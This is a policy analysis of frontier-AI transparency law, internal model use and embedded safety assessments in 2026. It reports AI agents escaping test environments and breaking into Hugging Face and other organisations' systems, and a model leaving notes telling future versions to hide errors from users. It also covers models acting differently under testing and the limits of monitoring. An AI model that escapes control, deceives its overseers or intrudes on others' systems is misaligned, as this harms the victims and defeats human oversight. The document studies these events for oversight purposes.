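System cards since then have included some unflattering facts. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) discusses the card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI disclosed that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and that the company released the model anyway, relying mainly on the model's own good behaviour. This disclosure allows outsiders to dispute the decision.

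People outside the state government and the companies know little about the confidential filings. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page explains the duty to file summaries on internal use, but the summaries are secret. The first official report on critical safety incidents isn't due until 2027, and it will omit anything that would endanger trade secrets or security.

An important test of the incident rules came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state considered the attack to be below the reporting threshold. Three of the four definitions of a reportable incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth requires the model to deceive its developer, so a model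 can break into another company's computers without meeting it.

OpenAI raised concerns about SB 53 before it passed but now wants it strengthened. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants developers to be required to monitor models in training and testing for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That would address the right stage of development, but a monitoring requirement would not by itself make developers report incidents. When California sued OpenAI over the attack in November, it alleged a public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices.

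Governor Newsom signed two laws on outside auditing in September. SB 813 creates a framework for independent audits, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that the registry starts only in 2029 and that an audit under SB 813 gives a company a limited benefit: a court may consider it if someone later sues over harm.

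Later that month, Newsom asked experts for stronger rules. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites apparent attempts to use AI to make biological weapons and cases of AI agents defeating companies' security. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight* (2026) reports that the options included placing independent auditors inside companies and adding loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack to the reporting rules.

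The recommendations came out on 18 November. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), they would have the state set minimum safety standards, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and widen incident reporting. They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its successors. These remain proposals, and a bill to adopt them would ordinarily not take effect until the January after it passed.

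### What Carnegie found unresolved

The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (2026) eight days before California's recommendations. Scott Singer led the writing, with Marta Ziosi and eleven others. They argue that a government that acts early may lock in a bad rule, while one that waits may be too late to prevent harm. They defend SB 53 because a reporting law lets the government collect evidence in the meantime. But they think California still has to decide which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how to sort incident reports.

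The level of detail matters because SB 53 punishes a company for breaking its own framework. Suppose Brackwater promises to delay any model that helps a novice with more than two of five steps in making a pathogen. The attorney general could check a test result against that promise. If Brackwater instead promises to "take appropriate measures" when risks are "severe", the attorney general has almost nothing to enforce. A company that worries about fines therefore has a reason to write a vaguer framework. The state could reduce this incentive by setting minimum contents, but those standards might soon become outdated.

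If Cal OES received a report every time an AI agent broke a minor rule, its handful of staff could miss a serious incident. But under the present definitions, it may not hear about even a serious break-in. Reports could be short for minor events and detailed when a model got out of its test environment or reached another organisation's systems.

The Carnegie paper also calls for more people and organisations able to check companies' claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, makes a harsher version of this criticism in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). It argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on press reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions. The Astra case partly supports ARI's argument, because readers of the system card could dispute OpenAI's reasoning but still had to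 trust its measurements.

*Trust but Verify* assesses a law that some of its contributors helped shape. Singer was also a lead writer of the California Report, on which the legislature built SB 53, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led that report, contributed to the Carnegie one too. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the Carnegie report, now works at OpenAI, and one of its writers has moved to Cal OES. Carnegie discloses all of this. These people know the law unusually well, but they have more reason than most to judge its basic design a success.

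### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers more models than California's law. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or knowing that it will. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or number of users. Providers must publish a summary of their training data and give technical documentation to the Commission's AI Office if it asks.

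The Code of Practice details the safety duties. A company that signs the safety chapter sends the AI Office its framework and, by the time of release, a report on the model's risks and safeguards. It has to publish summaries of these documents only if they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. The deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other kinds of serious harm. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days, even if nobody was hurt.

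The AI Office therefore receives more than California does, while the public may see less of the safety evidence. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and ask for corrective measures. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are only a few months old, and there is little public evidence of how the Office uses them. Requests for documents need not be made public, so outsiders might not know about them.

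Martino Lena argues that even full access would leave the Office dependent on companies' ideas of what is worth reporting. For example, when testers check whether a model can do something dangerous, the model may refuse to try. OpenAI counted such refusals by Astra as successes, which risks overestimating what the model can do but avoids mistaking refusal for inability. This was a reasonable choice, and OpenAI disclosed it, but another company could count refusals as failures and publish a figure that looks comparable.

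She proposes that the Office list the points in a model's development where companies must make such judgements, and require every provider to explain its decision at each. These explanations would be easier to compare than today's reports, and the EU would not have to decide which answer is right. They would still come from the companies, so the proposal would complement outside testing. Hungary has proposed going further and placing EU safety teams inside the labs.

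### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies from January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December is closer to California's law. According to her office's announcement, large developers must publish their safety protocols and report incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The law also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

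Illinois's law, SB 315, requires independent audits, which California's does not. Developers will need a compliance audit every year from 2028, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. An auditor could find out whether Brackwater ran the tests its framework requires. The audit wouldn't necessarily show whether those were the right tests, and its results will depend on who chooses the auditor and how much the auditor can see. Tam adds that Connecticut has passed a narrower law on whistleblowers and internal channels for reporting risks.

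*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), compares the California, New York and Illinois laws. AEI is a think tank that usually favours light regulation, but it calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* likewise finds a consensus emerging around published safety frameworks, and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as further examples.

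### One company under two laws

Suppose Brackwater earned $800 million last year and has signed the EU's Code. In February it starts training a model that will take 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations, and in June its engineers begin using the model in-house. In July an AI agent based on the model escapes a test, breaks into a supplier's server and copies some customer files. Nobody is hurt. Brackwater releases the model in California and Europe in October. The table shows what Brackwater has to disclose and to whom, assuming it publishes only what each set of rules requires.

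| Fact | Under SB 53 | Under the EU Act and Code |
|---|---|---|
| Where its chips are and how many it has | Nobody | Nobody |
| That a very large training run is under way | Nobody | The Commission |
| What kinds of data it trained on | Nobody | The public, in summary |
| Its safety framework | The public, with redactions | The AI Office; the public in summary, if needed |
| The redacted passages | Nobody, unless the state investigates | The AI Office |
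| Summary of risk tests at release | The public | The AI Office; the public, if needed |
| The detailed results behind that summary | Nobody | The AI Office |
| Its assessment of risks from internal use | Cal OES, in summary | Unclear before release |
| The break-in at the supplier | Probably nobody | The AI Office, if it is a serious breach |
| A loss of control that kills someone | Cal OES | The AI Office |

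The laws require Brackwater to disclose the most about its safety plans and the least about its resources. Someone who wants to know who is building frontier AI would learn more from Epoch AI's satellite images than from either set of documents. The public gets a report on Brackwater's progress when the model is released, four months after the engineers began using it. Officials in Europe should know earlier that a strong model is coming, but not how strong it will be.

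California could still learn of the break-in. One of Brackwater's safety staff might report it if they reasonably believed it showed a catastrophic danger. The supplier could tell the police or the press, and Brackwater itself might disclose it. Under SB 53's current definition of an incident, all of these disclosures would be voluntary.

If the agent had deceived Brackwater's monitoring system during the escape, the result could be different. Brackwater would be the first to decide whether the test was designed to provoke the deception and whether the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. If it answered these questions in its own favour, Cal OES would receive nothing to review.

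### Compute, revenue or spending?

These results hold only if Brackwater is large enough for the laws to cover it. Bommasani and colleagues regard thresholds as imperfect but necessary. They advise governments to choose a threshold that fits the rule's purpose, and to be ready to replace the measure as well as adjust the number.

Training compute has the advantage that a company can estimate it before training starts. Running at 35% of their peak speed, the 70,000 H100s at Brackwater's second site would pass the EU's threshold after about five days and California's after about 47. But outsiders couldn't estimate the run's compute closely enough to tell whether SB 53 applied, and the law doesn't require Brackwater to publish the figure.

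Each measure misses a different kind of developer:

| Threshold | Where it applies | Who could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁶ training operations | SB 53 | A company with efficient methods, or one that trains a small model on a larger model's answers |
| More than $500 million in revenue | SB 53's main duties | A well-funded start-up with no product |
| More than $1 billion a year on AI research | Anthropic's proposal, as an alternative to revenue | A lean developer, or one using computers that a government pays for |

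A revenue threshold spares small businesses paperwork, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a developer's models are. A start-up that raised $5 billion from investors, trained one of the world's most capable models and sold nothing would be a frontier developer under SB 53 but not a large one. It therefore wouldn't need a safety framework or have to send Cal OES summaries on internal use. If it never released the model, it wouldn't need a transparency report either. The test also uses the previous year's revenue, so a fast-growing company can remain outside the main rules for months after its first successful product.

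A law that counted research spending would cover that start-up. Anthropic proposed one in a June 2026 policy framework, according to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The proposal would cover developers of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. The drawback is that research spending depends on how a company does its accounting. A company might record some of its engineers' work as product development, and private companies don't usually publish accounts detailed enough for outsiders to notice.

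SB 53 may also cover small companies that modify open models. It counts the compute used in a model's original training run together with the compute used in later modifications. On one reading, a ten-person company that downloads a huge open model and spends a weekend adjusting it becomes a frontier developer. The compute threshold would then impose duties on a company that adds almost no risk, though the revenue threshold would exempt it from most of them.

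California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year afterwards, whether to change the law's definitions of who is covered. It must consider whether companies can know in advance if they are covered and whether others can verify it. Definitions based on compute and published revenue suit these aims. Measuring capability would be better for catching every dangerous model, but nobody can do that before training. One compromise is to ask for a short confidential notice from every developer above a low compute threshold, and for the full set of reports only from those that are rich, spend heavily or turn out to have a very capable model.

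### Congress and the states

The US federal government still doesn't regulate the development of frontier models, as Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* notes. Tam describes several bipartisan bills that would require independent audits, incident reports, tests before release or ways to suspend a dangerous system. None has become law, and the administration has preferred voluntary measures such as the White House accord.

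Anthropic has sent members of Congress its own draft bill. According to Baker Botts, developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers, and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. The draft also has a much stronger check on developers than SB 53 does. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer. If they found an imminent risk of a kind the bill lists, they would have 72 hours to report it.

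The draft would give the government only a narrow power to stop a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend it. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents disclosed so far has caused harm on that scale. The test concerns future risk, so a smaller incident could still be evidence, but the department would have to make that case in court, possibly while the model was still running.

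The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Supporters of a single national standard say a company should not have to follow different rules in every state for the same model. The Civitas Institute compares training a model to building a car's engine, and argues that a mistake by California would deprive people in other states of useful products, perhaps including safer self-driving cars. California accepted a version of this argument in SB 53, which stops its cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

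Opponents of overriding state AI laws worry about what would replace them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December President Trump issued an executive order aimed at discouraging state AI laws, and the Justice Department now has a task force that can challenge them in court. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called it "absurd" for Washington to do nothing and tell the states to do nothing too, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

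Wiener thinks SB 53 would make a good national standard, but ARI thinks it is too weak for that. Both positions are reasonable, because SB 53 would have different effects as a federal law than as a state law. As a state law, it leaves New York free to set a shorter deadline and Illinois to require audits. If Congress copied it and overrode other states' laws, those additions could disappear, and Congress would have to pass another law to fix the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed.

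The case for uniformity is strongest for paperwork, because a company shouldn't have to describe one incident in several formats to several offices. SB 53 already offers a way to avoid this. If Cal OES finds that a federal incident-reporting rule is at least as strict as California's, it can let developers file once, under the federal rule. California can withdraw its approval if the federal rule becomes weaker. This option covers only incident reports, but Congress could apply the same principle to frameworks and audits by setting a minimum that states may exceed. Developers wouldn't get the certainty of a single rulebook, which is mainly what those who want to override state law are asking for.

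## Evidence about unreleased models

Most of what reporting laws require companies to disclose about unreleased models goes only to officials. Everyone else depends on what companies choose to publish and on the few outsiders they give access to.

### Why staff get the model first

A company can use a new model internally as soon as it is better than the last one. Selling it takes longer, because the company has to build safeguards against malicious users, write a system card and find enough chips to serve customers. Some models are never released. OpenAI decided against releasing its next Astra model because the agent didn't stay within the scope of its tasks, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

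Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is an example from 2026. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's April risk report, which described the model as "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". Anthropic reported a mean productivity gain of 4x among its staff. Before allowing wide internal use, it spent 24 hours stress-testing the model's alignment (whether it acts as its developer intends). Before release, Anthropic published benchmark results and disclosed a leap in cyber capabilities. The public therefore knew roughly what the model could do, but few people outside the company could check.

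Anthropic has since introduced a longer wait of 14 days before its researchers can use a newly trained frontier model, according to a summary alongside EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The 24-hour and 14-day waits may not cover the same activities, so their lengths may not be directly comparable.

OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 these covered subjects such as deception and cyberattacks. But Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders often got only the final version, shortly before its release. Apollo points out that a model could run without authorisation inside the company, or tamper with the training of its successor, long before its release. The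 danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use, and a tester who can only send questions to the finished model learns little about these procedures.

OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, while still in training, began leaving notes that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Earlier joint research by Apollo and OpenAI had found that models may behave differently when they know someone is testing them. Someone who saw only the finished model could easily have missed both problems.

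### Fifteen questions about internal use

Charnock and colleagues' paper lists what developers should disclose about the models they use in-house. It covers any model that does "privileged tasks", meaning work that shapes the developer's own research, development or core infrastructure, even if the public also uses that model. Including public models makes sense because the same model can do more damage with access to Brackwater's training code than in a customer's chat window.

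| Category | What the developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones; scores on a few tests of AI research skills; the share of internal computing they use; how far their abilities differ from those of public models |
| Usage | Which tasks they do; how long they work without human steering; what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how |
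| Safety mitigations | What safeguards surround them; how the company has tried to defeat those safeguards; scores on tests of misaligned behaviour and of how easily people can monitor the model |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; rules and reporting channels for staff; which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond; how it reviews its practices; who has access |

The four researchers would start with four of these fifteen items: the difference in abilities between internal and public models, the safeguards, the share of pipeline changes that experts review, and the company's plan for handling worrying behaviour. They think these would be very useful and place little burden on companies.

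A developer could put the answers in its system cards, but it publishes those only when it releases a model. Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate report whenever internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. The report could be more detailed when the risk has changed more. If Brackwater's models had barely improved since the last report, Brackwater could mostly confirm its earlier reasoning, but a big jump in capability would call for a full account.

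### Trade secrets, security and racing

Some of the answers would help competitors. If Brackwater disclosed that its internal model belonged to a new family, other developers would learn about a large training run well before release. Charnock and colleagues suggest telling assessors and regulators first and the public after a short delay. Brackwater could also publish ratios instead of raw quantities. It might report that internal research uses 50% more computing than last quarter, without saying how many chips that takes.

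On security, the researchers distinguish methods that shape a model's behaviour from safeguards that catch violations. A company can usually explain how it trains a model to be honest without revealing a weakness, but details of its monitoring could help a thief or a misaligned model evade it. The company would share those details with trusted outsiders through encrypted channels of the kind auditors already use, and give the public a general description.

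Their answer on racing is weaker. They accept that competitors may speed up their own AI research if they see Brackwater moving computing power into internal use, and would send such figures only to regulators or to assessors bound by non-disclosure agreements. They call the remaining risk minimal because transparency also improves oversight. Better oversight is a reason to accept some extra racing, but it doesn't show that there would be little of it. One of their four priority items is how far internal models are ahead of public ones, and in the formal models this is the kind of fact that makes firms in a close race less careful. Giving that information to a regulator first would be safer.

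Companies may also fear embarrassment. Charnock and colleagues suggest that assessors could keep some reviews confidential, which might make companies more willing to allow them. But customers and journalists then couldn't press the company to fix what the assessors found.

### One answer for three audiences

One item, for example, covers human review of the training pipeline, the code and data that produce the next model. Suppose Brackwater's staff and AI agents made 4,000 changes to the pipeline last quarter and, according to company records, human experts reviewed 1,200 of them, or 30%.

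| Audience | What it receives |
|---|---|
| The public | The 30% figure, with a statement that AI systems checked the other changes |
| A regulator | The figure for each part of the pipeline, including the parts with the least review |
| An independent assessor | The log of all 4,000 changes, the review records and permission to question the reviewers |

Brackwater redacts the names of the least-reviewed parts from the public version because those names would show an attacker where to hide a harmful change, and it states that it removed them for security reasons. Readers can still ask why nobody read 70% of the changes.

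The assessor picks 400 changes at random and finds good evidence of human review for 88, or 22%. With a sample that size, the true figure is probably between 18% and 26%, so Brackwater's 30% is too high. The assessor can publish that range without revealing anything about the pipeline, and can also confirm that the redactions hide only what Brackwater described.

Even an accurate percentage is limited because it gives every change equal weight. A corrected spelling mistake counts as much as a new rule for rewarding the model, so Brackwater could raise its score by having people review thousands of trivial changes.

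Nobody outside Brackwater would have found the error without an assessor. Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders will struggle to verify reports on internal use. They think companies have little incentive to mislead, because the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires leave a written record that someone can later check against the facts. The record deters misleading reports only if the facts eventually come out.

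### Two claims about automated research

Companies publish some measures of their internal progress. Anthropic's index estimates the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". In September 2026 the company reported that this share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, so the figure doesn't mean that Claude runs a quarter of Anthropic's research alone. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to rate the work, so any bias they had in Claude's favour would affect the index.

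OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people directing the work and setting the priorities. OpenAI based this judgement on its own measurements. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

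Readers can't tell from these two claims which company is further ahead. Anthropic's figure is a share of all its research work, while OpenAI's milestone is the level of difficulty a system has reached on a certain kind of task. A company could pass OpenAI's test with a system that its staff rarely used. It could also score highly on an index like Anthropic's if its AI led many easy tasks. "Leading" and "succeeding with some human help" may overlap, but nobody has rated both companies' work by the same standard.

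An AI's share of research tasks can also rise without people giving up any of their work. Suppose Brackwater has 100 research tasks and its AI leads one. It then adds 34 small experiments that no human would have had time for, and the AI leads them all. If each task counts equally, the AI's share rises from 1% to 26%, although people still lead the same 99 tasks. Brackwater's research may have sped up a lot or very little, depending on how useful the 34 experiments were.

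Both companies have commercial reasons to look advanced and political reasons to look careful. Their claims are still useful as admissions that AI now does a substantial part of the work of building its successors. The items on Charnock and colleagues' list would be easier to compare, especially how long models work without human steering. OpenAI has also released data on its models' perplexity over time, which the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls an excellent sign. Perplexity is a precisely defined measure of how badly a model predicts text, though results depend on which text the company uses.

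### The White House accord and the pledges of access

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI accepted a four-point safety plan at the White House in late September 2026. Duball describes its main parts in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies promised internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and enough authority for the staff who oversee those controls. Third parties would assess the companies, and an independent board-level committee would review internal progress reports on the controls.

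The accord has no announced enforcement mechanism, though President Trump called it "morally binding." Its assessment requirements are broad, so each company has many details to settle with the assessors it picks. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised more. Earlier that month, Anthropic pledged to host embedded evaluators, independent researchers who work inside a company, and give them the same access as its employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. An auditor under the accord might confirm that Brackwater's monitoring was switched on, while an embedded evaluator could also read what the monitoring had flagged, ask the engineers about it and look for things it had missed.

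A smaller exercise at Anthropic shows why this is worth having, because it uncovered flaws that no one could have found by reading the company's published documents. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems the company uses to monitor and secure its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to Charnock and colleagues.

### OpenAI's November agreements

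On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations. Apollo is sending six people for four months. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is sending a team for six weeks from early December. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, and METR will look at reinforcement learning, the phase of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results.

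| Assessor | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to subvert their own controls or those of their successors, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, including unfinished versions; relevant code and training data; test results; records of flagged behaviour |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Unfinished versions of the model; transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
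| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests; many transcripts; safety cases |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs by examining the models' internal workings | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

Some of this evidence is new to outsiders. Apollo can see the results of reinforcement learning runs, including the rewards and, where available, the model's reasoning. If, for example, Brackwater's model failed at a coding task thousands of times and earned higher rewards for hiding the failure than for admitting it, training was teaching it to deceive. An assessor can measure that difference from these records, but would have to guess where the habit came from if it had only the finished model.

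Apollo plans two public reports, one on training and the other on tests, internal use, and whether people could detect subversive reasoning. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for removals because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. Goodfire will also publish some findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

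Apollo's terms set a stricter rule for conversations with staff. Suppose a Brackwater engineer tells an assessor that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. The assessor could publish this only if the company formally confirmed it or the assessor could establish it independently, for example from the logs. If the company refused to confirm it, the assessor could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but readers might not learn what information was missing.

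Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms most fully. Transluce has editorial control, apart from redactions. It will publish its findings on released models, but it can't publish any results about internal-only ones. A complete version that includes those results will go only to OpenAI and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company.

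Transluce isn't accepting payment for the pilot, though OpenAI will cover the computing costs and provide devices and workspace. Apollo generally charges the organisations it works for a market rate and refuses work where the payment depends on the result, according to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), but the pilot may have its own terms. Payment is a weaker reason for suspicion than it may seem, because even an unpaid assessor depends on the company's goodwill to be invited back.

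Transluce's terms include no rule on who may end the pilot early. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant their requests for further access. It also owns the devices they work on, so it could probably stop the work in practice. Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee. It will also publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI declined, so cutting the assessment short would at least be public.

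### What outsiders have reported so far

The November pilots have barely begun. Transluce's six weeks will run into January, and there is no date yet for Apollo's final report.

Earlier arrangements have produced reports on unreleased models. In May 2026 METR published the first risk assessment to compare companies' internal use of AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The report covered February and March and came out about seven weeks after that period. This was much sooner than if METR had waited for every model to be released, but still a long delay when companies may improve their systems every few weeks.

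METR (2026) also evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI provided two versions of the model, along with its raw chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before answering) and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR disclosed at the top of its report that it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published text. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI asked for changes. Apollo's terms are better on this point because they rule out redactions made merely to hide bad news.

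### The dispute over "employee-like" access

The pilots give outsiders much less access than employees have. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. In October, METR had described what it would ideally want for studying unreleased models, including the training code and the company's simulation tools. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than that proposal.

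Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo can speak freely only with staff OpenAI has approved, and it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it. Von Arx objects to these limits because colleagues help you find your blind spots. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

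Apollo became involved in the disagreement in early December, when its head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, answered that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Chen said that assessors had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, along with transcripts, monitoring systems and staff, and that Apollo could request more.

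Both descriptions could be accurate. The largest reinforcement learning run is a lot of material, but it is one part of one model's training. Neither man has publicly named a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't judge who is being unreasonable. But one claim Apollo has to assess is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and training records alone can't settle that. Nightingale's researchers predict that Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

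### Access and independence

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a company can't have the final say over much of an investigation and still call it independent. It objects to OpenAI approving the people on the teams and setting different terms for each. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support its description of OpenAI's control.

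Some of that control is reasonable, such as screening assessors, because anyone with access to unreleased models could leak or steal something valuable. OpenAI's rules also include cooling-off periods and conflict-of-interest disclosures. Choosing which employees an assessor may question is harder to defend on security grounds when those employees already have the information.

Goodfire has the weakest claim to be an outside check. It mainly serves OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi compares its role to contract work. The same article relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Its work may make OpenAI's models safer while telling the public very little.

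Thezvi thinks the pilots are worthwhile but fall short of Altman's pledge, and makes the more important criticism that none of the four assignments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also said publicly that the arrangement would make it easy to hide things. OpenAI ostensibly fired them for improperly sharing information while working with outsiders, and the firings may make other employees wary of speaking frankly to an assessor.

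Narrow access with a clear account of its limits is better than an unexplained certificate. Transluce published the terms of its work before starting, as Bommasani and colleagues want outside testers to do. The test of this arrangement will be whether OpenAI grants the broader access that both organizations intend for a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027, especially if the first report is critical.

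### What an assessor still can't establish

An assessor who finds subversion can show that it happened, but finding none proves much less. Suppose an assessor reads 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts of Brackwater's internal use and sees no attempts at subversion. With 95% confidence, the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. But if Brackwater's models do two million tasks a month, that result is consistent with as many as 2,000 attempts a month. If the assessor would recognise only half of such attempts, the limit doubles to 4,000.

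This calculation also assumes that Brackwater handed over a complete set of transcripts to sample from. If the records left out one team's work, the assessor might never know it existed. When METR and another group investigated the July attack on Hugging Face, they had six days on site and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers.

Tests of what a model can do have a similar weakness. OpenAI warned in a May 2026 guide that a claim about capability is only as strong as the effort to draw it out. A standard set of tools makes results comparable, but a model may do better with tools designed for it. If a model fails an assessor's test, that shows only that it failed under those conditions, and the company's own engineers may know how to make it succeed.

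An assessment also covers only certain models over a set period. Brackwater could pass in March, train a stronger model in April and give it more freedom in May. Assessment therefore has to continue, and the company has to allow it. Even an assessor with an employee's access who found a serious danger might be unable to stop the model, because Brackwater would still decide whether to keep using it.

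## What incidents, leaks and lawsuits brought to light

In 2026, AI agents from several frontier developers got into other organisations' computers without permission. These incidents let outsiders compare what a company had published about its precautions with what came out afterwards. The best-documented cases happened while companies were testing models, a stage that outsiders rarely see.

### How long the news took

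The table covers four cases. Where it has "by", the company or the public may have known earlier.

| Event | When it happened | When the company knew | When those affected or officials heard | When the public learned, and from whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face noticed the attack itself; OpenAI told it who was responsible on 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face, which didn't know the source; 21 July, from OpenAI |
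| OpenAI's agents enter an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 10 September | The Australian government on 10 September | By 16 November, when California's complaint described access to Australian government sites |
| Anthropic's models break into outside organisations | From April | By 30 July | Unconfirmed | 30 July, from Anthropic |
| Google's AI reaches an outside system | May | By September | Unconfirmed | September, from a press report that Google then confirmed |

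The Hugging Face attack became public fastest, mainly because the victim noticed it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion by an autonomous AI system, which the company had already reported to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data were safe. It discovered its role on 20 July, when the two companies realized they were looking at the same stolen credentials, and told the public a day later. Most of the delay came from OpenAI not noticing what its agents had done, with very little due to reluctance to admit it.

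The other cases took much longer to become known. Australia's government learned of the intrusion into Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, after 84 days. The public didn't learn of Anthropic's and Google's incidents for at least three months. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. Meta has also said that its AI hacked into places it shouldn't have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

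The law did little to speed up disclosure. California considered the Hugging Face attack below its reporting threshold. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the EU's duty to report serious incidents applies to models on the market, and OpenAI never put the research model that did most of the damage on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the attack, was on the market, so OpenAI may still have had to report the attack to the EU.

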